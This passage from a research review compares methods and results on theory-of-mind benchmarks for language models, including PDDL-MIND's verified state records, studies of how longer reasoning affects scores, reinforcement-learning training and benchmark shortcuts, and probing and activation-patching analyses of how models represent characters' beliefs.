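Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, built a system called PDDL-MIND for this purpose. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a notation for describing planning problems to a computer. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, a person can open a cupboard only if they are in the same room, and once they open it they have seen what is inside. Yi and colleagues wrote one small set of rules for moving, opening, closing, picking up, putting down and speaking. The system then works in four steps:

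1. A language model turns the opening description into formal facts, such as "Karen is in the kitchen".
2. The model turns the rest of the story into a list of formal actions.
3. An ordinary program goes through the list in order. It carries out each action whose preconditions hold, updates the facts, and skips any action that is impossible.
4. The language model receives the resulting record and answers the question, reasoning step by step.

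In one of the paper's examples, Karen is in the kitchen. She walks to the fridge, opens and closes it, then opens and closes the microwave. The text has already listed what each container holds.

| Action proposed by the model | What the program does | New on Karen's "seen" list |
|---|---|---|
| (Start of the story) | | fridge, table, microwave |
| Move from the kitchen to the fridge | Skips it, because the fridge is not a room | |
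| Open the fridge | Carries it out | two bowls, a bottle of wine |
| Close the fridge | Carries it out | |
| Open the microwave | Carries it out | salmon, a condiment bottle, chips |
| Close the microwave | Carries it out | |

The question is whether Karen is more likely to be looking for a bag of chips or a remote control. The correct answer is the remote control, because she saw the chips and left them there. GPT-4o had a correct record of this and still chose the chips. It wrote that Karen might be looking for something else, then rejected the remote control because she hadn't touched anything connected with one.

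For a conversation, the program keeps a "heard" list for each person and adds every remark made while that person is present.

### Scores with and without the record

Karen's story comes from *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a test with 600 questions about 134 videos in which a person searches a simulated home for an everyday object. Each video comes with a written description, and some questions require both the video and the description. Half of the questions are about what the person believes and half are about what they are looking for. Each question has two possible answers. Neither is certain, but one is clearly more likely.

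Many of these questions reverse the usual false-belief item, because the reader has to infer a belief from an action. In one, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that contains chips, a remote control and wine. The reader has to decide whether, if she has been trying to get a cupcake, she thinks there is one in the cabinet. She probably does, because she is about to open it.

Yi and colleagues also used FANToM and MuMA-ToM, a test with 900 items in which several people act and talk. These are GPT-4o's scores:

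| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Formal actions, no verified record | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Formal actions and verified record | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

Rewriting the story as formal actions produces most of the gain, and the verified record adds 11 points on MMToM-QA and 9 on MuMA-ToM. When GPT-4o had to write its own rules for what each action does, it scored lower on all three tests than with the fixed rules and no verification. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these tests mainly because they read and track state unreliably, and much less because of limits in belief reasoning.

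The FANToM column is hard to interpret because its figures measure different things. Yi and colleagues describe the 80.0% as an average over questions about answerability and information access, but their breakdown by question type gives GPT-4o 76.6% and 72.9% on these, an average of about 75%. The human figure of 87.5% is the stricter score for whole sets of questions. The paper also compares the 80.0% with a rival method's 54.7%, which is a strict score too.

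On MMToM-QA, most of the improvement was on questions about goals, meaning what the person was looking for, rather than beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy on goals rose from 43.5% with reasoning alone to 85.7% with the full system, while its accuracy on beliefs rose from 85.3% to 91.0%. The difference is even clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model tested, which improved from 51.5% to 89.0% on goals but scored 93.3% on beliefs without the system and 92.7% with it. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o's 43.5% suggests that it favoured certain wrong answers, perhaps objects that the person had seen and left, like Karen's chips. The MuMA-ToM results support the paper's conclusion better, since GPT-4o's accuracy on belief questions there rose from 57.8% to 88.7%.

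### How much belief inference the record does

The record includes both the state of the world and who has seen and heard what. The usual rule for updating beliefs depends on what each character has perceived, so working this out is a large part of inferring a belief. PDDL-MIND's program does that part for the model.

The record helps even more with conversations. In the FANToM sample about workouts, Gina's "heard" list would leave out what Anna said about motivation before Gina arrived, so a model could tell that Gina doesn't know it just by checking the list. So if a model scores higher with the record, we can't tell whether it had been failing at state tracking or at belief inference. One way to separate the two would be to give the model a record of where people and objects are, without the "seen" and "heard" lists. Yi and colleagues did not report such a test.

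They examined 40 of the remaining errors, 20 each from MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the model had classified a kitchen cabinet as a place, so the program let David move into it and then skipped everything he did in the kitchen. In the other 27, the record was correct and GPT-4o reasoned badly from it, as it did about Karen.

GPT-4o was still wrong on about 12% of questions, so Yi and colleagues estimate the share of errors due to reasoning alone as

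$$12\% \times \frac{27}{40} \approx 8\%$$

With only 40 cases, the 8% figure could reasonably be anywhere from 6% to 10%. That is still far below the 39% and 58% of questions that GPT-4o got wrong on the two tests without help, so the system removes most of the errors. But 8% probably understates how often GPT-4o would make mistakes in belief inference on its own, because the "seen" and "heard" lists already supplied part of the inference.

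### From what a character saw to what the character believes

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested separately whether models can identify which characters perceived an event and whether they can infer what those characters then believe. They labelled each sentence in a sample of ToMi stories, and each remark in FANToM's short conversations, with the characters who perceived it.

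Eight models identified the right people for an average of 78.1% of the sentences in ToMi and 92.6% of the remarks in FANToM. Most did about as well when a character had missed something as when nobody had. The researchers then gave the models the correct labels along with the story and asked the usual belief questions. In a third condition, they removed everything that the character had not perceived. The table shows accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions:

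| Model | Story alone | Story with correct labels | Only what the character perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0% | 72.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 86.3% | 99.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7% | 38.4% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3% | 32.0% | 98.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7% | 60.7% | 97.0% |

Knowing who saw what hardly helped on these questions, but removing what the character had missed nearly solved them. Jung and colleagues conclude that models are weak at suppressing irrelevant information, an ability psychologists call inhibitory control. This agrees with Braüner's analysis, in which a reader must set aside the latest information about where the object is.

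The labels helped more than the table shows, though. They raised every model's accuracy on the true-belief questions, and if both kinds of question count equally, four of the five models improved by 8 or 9 points. The exception, Llama 3 70B, fell by 48 points on false beliefs and rose by 36 on true ones, so it seems to have become more likely to name the object's real location. The labels were in JSON, a structured data format, with each sentence listed alongside its perceivers, and this unusual layout may have affected how Llama read the story.

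The scores near 100% show that the model can read a short story, but they provide little evidence about whether it can infer a false belief. Once the researchers have deleted the move that Sally missed, the marble never leaves the basket in the remaining text. The model only has to say where the marble is, and doesn't have to represent a belief that differs from the facts.

PDDL-MIND's record lists separately what each character saw and heard. It may therefore work partly for the same reason as the filtered stories, which present the character's view of events and leave less for the model to ignore.

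### Writing out everyone's beliefs

Researchers can also ask a model to list what every character believes, then check the list. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) does this with 895 stories from ToMBench. In the extraction task, the model lists the story's facts and each character's relevant beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In the labelling task, the model receives a finished list and labels each entry in seven ways, such as whether it is true, how deeply nested it is, and whether other characters share it.

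The best labelling score was 85.95%, by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always choosing the commonest label would give about 57%. The best extraction score was an F1 of 61.63%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. As with DToM-Track, F1 combines two shares, here precision $P$ (how many of the model's entries match something in the answer key) and recall $R$ (how many of the key's entries the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

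If 80% of a model's entries match the key but they cover only half of the key, its F1 is 61.5%. A model can't do well by listing only a few safe entries, because even if all of them matched, covering a tenth of the key would give an F1 of only 18%.

Choosing from a few labels is a different kind of task from writing an open-ended list, so the gap between 85.95% and 61.63% doesn't show that models go wrong at extraction. The breakdown of the extraction scores is more informative, because all nine models did better on facts than on characters' first-order beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 78.5% on facts and 52.9% on these beliefs. Part of this difference may be due to the task, since a character has so many beliefs that the model has to guess which ones the answer key includes.

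Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key for all 895 stories. Bawatneh and colleagues chose the model after comparing several models' annotations of 21 other stories with human annotations. Its labels were 94.42% accurate, but its extraction score against the human annotations was only 72.88%, so a careful person might also score well below 100% against its key.

GPT-5 decided which entries matched. When the researchers gave this job to Llama 3.3 70B, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. Replacing Claude's key with one by Mistral Large raised them by 2 to 7 points. The ranking of the models changed little in either case, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the 61.63% figure.

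Models that accurately listed what characters knew did not always answer questions accurately, and vice versa. Gemma 3 27B had the second-best extraction score but came last of the nine models on ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories. A model sometimes answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent. A model that makes this mistake could easily fail on a different question about the same story.

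### What each aid does for the model

Several other aids also take over part of the work, and their results give further clues about where models fail. The table compares how they divide the work:

| Aid | Who keeps the record of events | Who works out what a character perceived | What the model finally answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimToM | Nobody | The model, in a separate prompt | The belief question, from a filtered story |
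| SymbolicToM | A program, with help from language models | The program | A question about reality, from a filtered story |
| PDDL-MIND | A program | The program | The belief question, from the record |
| Thought tracing | The model | The model | The belief question, from the story and notes on the character's likely thoughts |

SimToM, the method in *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), uses two prompts. The first asks the model which events a character knows about, and the second gives it only those events and asks the question. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 67% to 81%. Accuracy was only 59% when a single prompt contained both instructions, perhaps because the model could still see the whole story when it answered. Using two prompts was not enough by itself, since accuracy was only 32% when the first asked for general step-by-step reasoning.

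When people filtered the stories without knowing the question, GPT-3.5 reached 96%. This matches Jung and colleagues' finding that the questions are easy once the events the character missed are removed from the story. But filtering can remove information that other questions require. GPT-3.5 scored only 82% with the human-filtered stories across all types of ToMi question, including those about where the object really is.

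Taking someone's perspective can also require adding information. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about more natural texts. From a blog post about a love interest who hadn't replied to a message, GPT-3.5 sensibly inferred that the person might have been busy with schoolwork. In another case it invented a premise.

SymbolicToM, introduced in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, takes over more of the language model's work by storing each character's beliefs as a graph whose links join people, objects and places. One graph represents what Bob believes, another represents what Bob thinks Alice believes, and so on. After each sentence, the program identifies which characters witnessed the event and updates a graph only if every character whose beliefs it represents was a witness. With $n$ characters and nesting up to depth $m$, it needs up to $n^m$ graphs, or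 625 for five characters and a depth of four.

To answer "Where does Bob think Alice will look for the celery?", the program finds the graph for Bob's view of Alice, retrieves the sentences behind it, and asks the model "Where is the celery?", so the model doesn't have to answer a question about belief. A version of GPT-3 scored 92% on ToMi with the program, 38 points higher than without it. On three sets of stories with new plot structures, the program raised GPT-4's scores from 58%, 62% and 97% to 100% on each. Another GPT-3 model, which was trained on ToMi, scored 98.5% on ToMi but only 51%, 68% and 32% on the new structures.

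These gains show how much a reliable record can help, but not that the language model has become better at belief inference, since it no longer does any. The program also relies on the crude rule that anyone in a place sees everything that happens there. The paper notes that this rule would fail if the place were a whole country. Jung and colleagues found that it failed even inside a room, because the program counted everyone present as aware of a character's unspoken opinion.

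Thought tracing leaves all the steps to a language model but makes it consider several possibilities. Kim and colleagues have the model go through a story and, at each step, keep four written guesses about what a character is thinking. Whenever the character acts, the model rates how likely the action would be if each guess were true, choosing from six options that range from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". If $\ell_i$ is the rating of guess $i$ as a number, its weight is

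$$w_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}$$

If the four ratings are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the best guess gets half the total weight and the worst gets about 6%. When most of the weight is on one or two guesses, the method draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights, so unlikely guesses tend to disappear. The method then adds a summary of the weighted guesses to the story as notes for the model that answers the question.

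On a reworded version of ToMi, thought tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy on false beliefs from 38.5% to 84.5%, but lowered it on true beliefs from 80.5% to 67.5%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o assuming more often that characters are mistaken. On FANToM, GPT-4o's "All" score was 54.7% with thought tracing and step-by-step reasoning together, compared with 40.7% with step-by-step reasoning alone.

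The same combination raised GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA's belief questions from 74.5% to 93.1%, but raised its score on goal questions only from 39.8% to 42.9%. Most of the gain from PDDL-MIND, by contrast, was on goal questions. The two tests used different samples of questions, and one of them replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that GPT-4o needs one kind of help to infer what someone believes and another to infer what they are looking for.

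Much of the benefit of these aids may depend on having a program do the filtering and tracking. Saxena and colleagues used prompts alone to imitate SimToM and SymbolicToM on three small open models, so the models had to do both tasks themselves. The SymbolicToM prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Hi-ToM from 41.4% to 47.5%, while Qwen 2.5 7B did best on that benchmark with a prompt to write its own notes on beliefs, which raised its score from 40.7% to 43.8%. Both models improved far more, to about 60%, when the prompt included up to four answered questions from the same group of stories.

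## Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models do some of this record-keeping unprompted in their written reasoning. Two studies from early 2026 differ on how much this helps them follow what characters believe. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models often did worse than non-reasoning models, and that reasoning for longer could lower their scores. Ian de Haan, Peter van der Putten and Max van Duijn, in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning made it harder to lead models into mistakes.

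### Nine models on three tests

Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on Hi-ToM, ToMBench and ToMATO. To create the conversations in *ToMATO* (2025), copies of Llama 3 70B with different personalities talked to each other and also wrote out their characters' thoughts. Each question has four options and is about a belief, desire, emotion, intention or piece of knowledge. In one conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan to admit that something is wrong, and the question is how Liam feels as he does so. The options include frustration that Ethan isn't being open and anxiety about raising Ethan's money troubles, which Ethan hasn't mentioned yet.

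Each cell gives the score of the ordinary model, then that of the reasoning model:

| Models compared | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
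| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Reasoning models scored higher than non-reasoning models in every comparison on ToMBench, but lower in every comparison on ToMATO and in three of the five on Hi-ToM. Only the Qwen3 rows compare the same model with and without reasoning, and there reasoning helped one of the two sizes on Hi-ToM but not the other.

In the Hi-ToM column, the ordinary models were apparently told to reason on half of the questions, so the column doesn't quite compare reasoning with no reasoning. One of the two published copies of each question asks for step-by-step reasoning, as You and colleagues note. Elsewhere in their paper, Gong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.5% without this request and 72.3% with it, which average to 69.4%, exactly its score in the table. Qwen3 32B's 52.5% and 64.7% likewise average to its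 table score of 58.6%.

Gong and colleagues take the gain from these instructions as evidence that a moderate amount of reasoning works best. They may be right, but the two copies' recorded answers sometimes differ, which could account for part of the gain.

### More thinking, lower scores

DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. This is weak evidence that length does harm, because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Varying how long a model reasons about the same questions is more informative.

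OpenAI's o3 has an adjustable reasoning effort setting. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest setting and 69.3% at the highest. The setting made almost no difference on ToMATO or ToMBench. Stopping Qwen3 8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and making it answer immediately raised its Hi-ToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%.

A limit on output length may explain much of this. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. English text averages four or five characters per token, so a response that hit the limit would be about 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, which is where DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster. A response cut off there may never have reached an answer. Gong and colleagues don't explain how they marked unfinished responses, or whether the limit applied when they varied o3's reasoning effort.

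Qwen3 8B's result fits this explanation well. Its 48.1% comes from the main experiment, so the model had at most 2,048 tokens there, only about 550 more than in the run that scored 70.6%. It's hard to see how a few hundred extra tokens of thought could cost 22 points, but easy to see how a missing answer could. For o3, suppose that it finished every response at low effort and that its finished answers were equally accurate at both settings. The share $x$ of unfinished responses at high effort that would account for the whole fall is then

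$$83.8\% \times (1-x) = 69.3\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 17\%$$

This is plausible if the limit applied, because OpenAI counts a model's hidden reasoning towards its output limit. If the limit didn't apply, o3's drop in performance is good evidence that longer reasoning can make results worse.

The limit might also explain part of the change in scores when Gong and colleagues removed Hi-ToM's 15 answer options. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3 8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% without it. The researchers read the models' workings and concluded that, when given a list, the models looked for reasons to pick each option and neglected to work through the story. But going through 15 options also uses tokens, so removing them may have let more responses finish.

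Gong and colleagues also tried hiding the options until a model had finished thinking. This helped on Hi-ToM but not on the other two tests. One ToMBench question asks why a manager nods to an employee as he walks past. A model that thinks about this before seeing the options may settle on a good reason that isn't among them.

A shortage of tokens doesn't explain the results on ToMATO as well, because very long wrong answers were less common there. Reasoning models still did slightly worse, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Perhaps this is because the correct answer is the thought a model wrote for the character, and longer reasoning turns up more alternatives that also fit the conversation.

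### Fourteen questions about altered stories

De Haan and colleagues tested Claude with thinking on and off, and also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. They gave two marks for a correct answer with a correct explanation, and one if the model came close or corrected itself when asked why. The scores here are fractions of the maximum.

Every model got full marks on the classic false-belief stories, and all but Grok-3-mini, which scored 0.67, got full marks on the second-order version. Thinking made no overall difference to Claude's performance on stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffs. The researchers therefore wrote eight new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had already seen the originals. They report results for seven of them, with two questions per story.

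| Altered story | Claude, thinking off | Claude, thinking on | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box with a misleading label | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Road sign that the driver can't read | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| A friend has said to ignore the label | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The character filled and labelled the box | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
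| Flower moved from a clear bag to an aquarium | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Flower moved from *on* a chest to *on* a suitcase | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A phone call announces the move | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Claude scored 10 out of 14 with thinking and 7 without. The difference consists of six half marks, and it could have been larger if the researchers had marked only first answers. In one question, Jake has just put toys in a shoe box and written "nike shoes" on it himself. Without thinking, Claude said he would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and got half a mark.

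Nearly every model failed the two stories about the flower. Adu puts the flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room, where he can presumably see the flower. With thinking on, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The summary of its reasoning covers what Adu knew when he left, but not what he can see when he returns.

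De Haan and colleagues doubt that Claude was only matching a familiar plot. They suggest that these two stories require a reader to picture the room. But the story about the see-through shoe box also requires some idea of what is visible, and the reasoning models did well on it. The difference may be that the shoe-box story says "you can see what is inside", whereas the flower stories leave the reader to infer what is visible. That would agree with Pi and colleagues' findings on transparent containers. The flower stories also say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which points towards the wrong answer. No people answered these questions, so we don't know how many would have been misled too.

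De Haan and colleagues conclude more broadly that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. The half marks are consistent with this, since Claude without thinking could often correct itself. A proper test, which they recommend but didn't run, would be to give an ordinary model many attempts at each question and check whether any are correct.

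### Depth, effort and the kind of mistake

Gong and colleagues think longer reasoning backfires mainly on complex questions, and most of de Haan and colleagues' questions were fairly simple. That could explain why the two studies disagree, but newer results count against it. HopToM's questions are harder than Hi-ToM's, yet extended thinking roughly tripled the fourth- and fifth-order scores of the four models that You and colleagues tested in September 2026. Prompting the models to reason step by step helped less, averaging 39.3% at fourth order, compared with 60.5% for extended thinking. Higher-order questions therefore don't make long reasoning harmful in current models, at least when the models answer in their own words.

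Answer options don't have a consistent effect either. Without extended thinking, seven options raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on HopToM from 34.2% to 44.0% but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 36.2% to 30.0%.

How a model uses its tokens also matters. You et al. tested two prompting methods, TimeToM and RecToM, that each called the model more than 30 times per story. They scored 55.3% and 54.9% on HopToM, while a single request for step-by-step reasoning scored 55.2%. The researchers' own method, HopTrace, scored 76.6% with a small fraction of the tokens. In HopTrace, the model makes one list of who observed each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program looks up the answers. Extended thinking also helped here, raising HopTrace's fourth-order score from 70.3% to 83.2%.

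More effort can also change which mistakes a model makes without changing how many. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores from the thought-tracing study for two older OpenAI models on a reworded version of ToMi:

| Model and effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
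| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The longer o3-mini reasoned, the more often it treated characters as mistaken, including those who weren't. Its accuracy on false beliefs became nearly perfect, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell, so its average didn't change. In contrast, o1's accuracy on true beliefs rose with more reasoning effort.

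On some tasks, extra thinking hardly changes accuracy. Bawatneh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label beliefs from 21 short stories, and it was 93.0% accurate with thinking off and 92.9% with it on. GPT-5 was 92.0% accurate at low reasoning effort and 92.5% at medium.

Longer reasoning can also hurt performance on tasks other than theory of mind, although Gong and colleagues suggest otherwise when they contrast theory of mind with mathematics and programming. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that Claude models became less accurate at simple counting problems as they reasoned for longer, particularly when the problems contained several distracting details. Qwen3 32B got better or worse depending on how the researchers varied the length of its reasoning.

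### Training models to reason about beliefs

Developers could also train models specifically to reason about beliefs. Yi-Long Lu, Chunhui Zhang and colleagues did this in a project called ToM-RL, described in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Small Qwen 2.5 models practised on 3,200 questions, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned 3 points for a right answer in the required format, −1 for a wrong answer in that format, and −3 for the wrong format. Apart from a scaling factor, training strengthened or weakened each attempt according to how far its reward $r_i$ was from the average:

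$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

If four of the 16 attempts are right and the rest are wrong but correctly formatted, the average reward is 0, so the right ones get $A = 3$ and the wrong ones $A = -1$. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning makes sense.

The researchers trained the models on Hi-ToM-style questions only up to third order. On fourth-order questions, accuracy still rose from 23.8% to 85.8% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 17.8% to 94.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for long texts. The larger model's written reasoning seems to have been useful, since GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when the researchers gave it that reasoning with the conclusions removed. But models with 3 billion parameters or fewer stopped explaining their answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter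 while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%.

Lu and colleagues also trained the models to produce the right answers with no reasoning. The smallest model then scored 88.2% on the fourth-order questions, slightly better than it did with reinforcement learning. Evidently, a model can do well on these tests without writing out its reasoning about the characters' beliefs.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, blame the training data. They found that one rule, naming the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left, gives the right answer to 95% of Hi-ToM questions in a held-out sample. They asked a language model to propose such rules for eight tests and also looked for telltale wording. Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM failed this check, while OpenToM, ToMATO and two others passed. They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a test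 from each group:

| Training | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 46.4% |
| Right answers only | 95.8% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 96.1% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 94.3% | 89.1% |

Written reasoning made little difference on ExploreToM, where all three methods scored within two points of each other, but it clearly helped on OpenToM, especially with characters' attitudes, where the model scored 76% with written reasoning and 36% without. After training on OpenToM, the model that reasoned also improved on a different test, ToMATO, from 67.5% to 70.4%, while the one trained only on right answers fell to 56.8%. When Zhong and colleagues made small edits to OpenToM that reversed the right answers, such as changing "like" to "dislike", the model that reasoned lost 8 points and the other lost 17.

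A test that passes the check may still have shortcuts, since passing means only that the search didn't find a strong one. But the results help explain ToM-RL's findings, because its models were trained on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, which required little reasoning. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) also used reinforcement learning to train a small model on existing tests, and concluded that the ability the model gained did not generalise.

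*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) trains models to write a short if–then rule before they answer, linking what a character perceives to what the character believes and does. Models often missed this link in SimpleToM's stories about mouldy crisps and hidden snakes. Training models to copy such rules didn't reliably improve their answers, but reinforcement learning with the rules raised average accuracy by 7.2% over reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning. The models also used fewer thinking tokens.

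## How models compute a character's belief internally

A model that answers immediately doesn't write down who saw what, so it has to work out a character's belief in the numbers the network computes as it runs. In open-weight models, researchers can read and change these numbers during the run. Since 2024, several groups have done this with short stories about belief.

### Layers, attention heads and activation patching

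In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes a question about what Bob believes the bottle contains and ends with "Answer:". The correct next word is "beer".

Each layer of the model adds to the list of numbers for every token, including the final colon. If $r_t^{(\ell)}$ is the list for token $t$ when it reaches layer $\ell$, then

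$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $m$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately, and $a$ comes from attention. This running total is the residual stream. Because layers add to it, information that an early layer writes at "Bob" can still be there many layers later.

Only attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains dozens of attention heads. From the token it is working on, a head computes a query $q_t$, and from each token up to that point it computes a key $k_s$ and a value. It then weights each of those tokens by

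$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query, and brings back the weighted values. The match between query and key settles where the head gets its information, and the value settles what it gets. A head working on the final colon can therefore fetch "beer" if its query matches the key at that word.

Activation patching shows which of these lists affect the answer. Suppose the story is about David and Carla, but the question is still about Bob. The model answers "unknown", as its instructions require when a character has no belief about the container. The researchers then run the model on the original story, save the list at Bob's name, and use it to replace the list at David's name in the David run. At some layers, this changes the answer to "beer", although the text still contains David's name and not Bob's in the story.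 Repeating the swap at every layer and for different words shows where the model holds the information needed to answer.

### Reading a belief and changing it

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports that a character's belief can be read from the outputs of attention heads. In one of the stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the output of each head in Mistral 7B at the last token.

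For each head they trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the head's output $x$ into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Each probe learns $w$ and $b$ during training. One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think so. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

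A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also tried changing it. They trained probes to distinguish all four combinations of fact and belief, and took from them the direction that indicates "true according to Noor, but actually false". They then added this direction to the outputs of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about beliefs:

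| Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, direction added | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B, direction added | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Adding random directions made almost no difference. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which the model was right both when the character saw the change and when the character missed it. Mistral improved a lot on this measure. DeepSeek hardly improved, so the added direction mostly made it treat characters as mistaken more often, whether or not they were.

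The direction also had some effect on other questions, raising Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% in predicting what a mistaken character would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of other people's beliefs change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, while representations of the facts are fairly stable. That would help explain why small edits to a story can disrupt a model's answers.

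### Looking back for the drink

Being able to read a belief doesn't explain how the model arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked this out in some detail for the restaurant story, mainly in Llama 3 70B. They propose that the model gets to "beer" in four steps:

1. It labels things by order of mention. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second. The labels for characters and objects are present at those words in layers 20 to 34.
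2. It binds each drink to a person and a container. Copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle move to the word "beer", where they act as an address. In layers 33 to 38, the list at "beer" contains this address and beer's own label, "first drink".
3. It uses the question to find the right label. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and copies of their labels move to the final colon, where they act as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so an attention head fetches the label "first drink". The colon holds this label in layers 34 to 52.
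4. It uses the label to find the word. "First drink" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the label at "beer", and between layers 52 and 56 a head fetches the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each match between a pointer and an address a lookback. They suggest that models learn to use lookbacks because they process a story before the question appears. Storing an address with each fact lets them retrieve whichever fact the question requires.

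The most striking evidence comes from patching the final colon. In the original run, the question is about Carla and the cup, and the answer is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob comes second with another new drink. The answer there is "tea". The researchers copied the list at the colon from the second run into the original run, one layer at a time:

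| Layer of the copied list | Answer in the original run |
|---|---|
| No patch | coffee |
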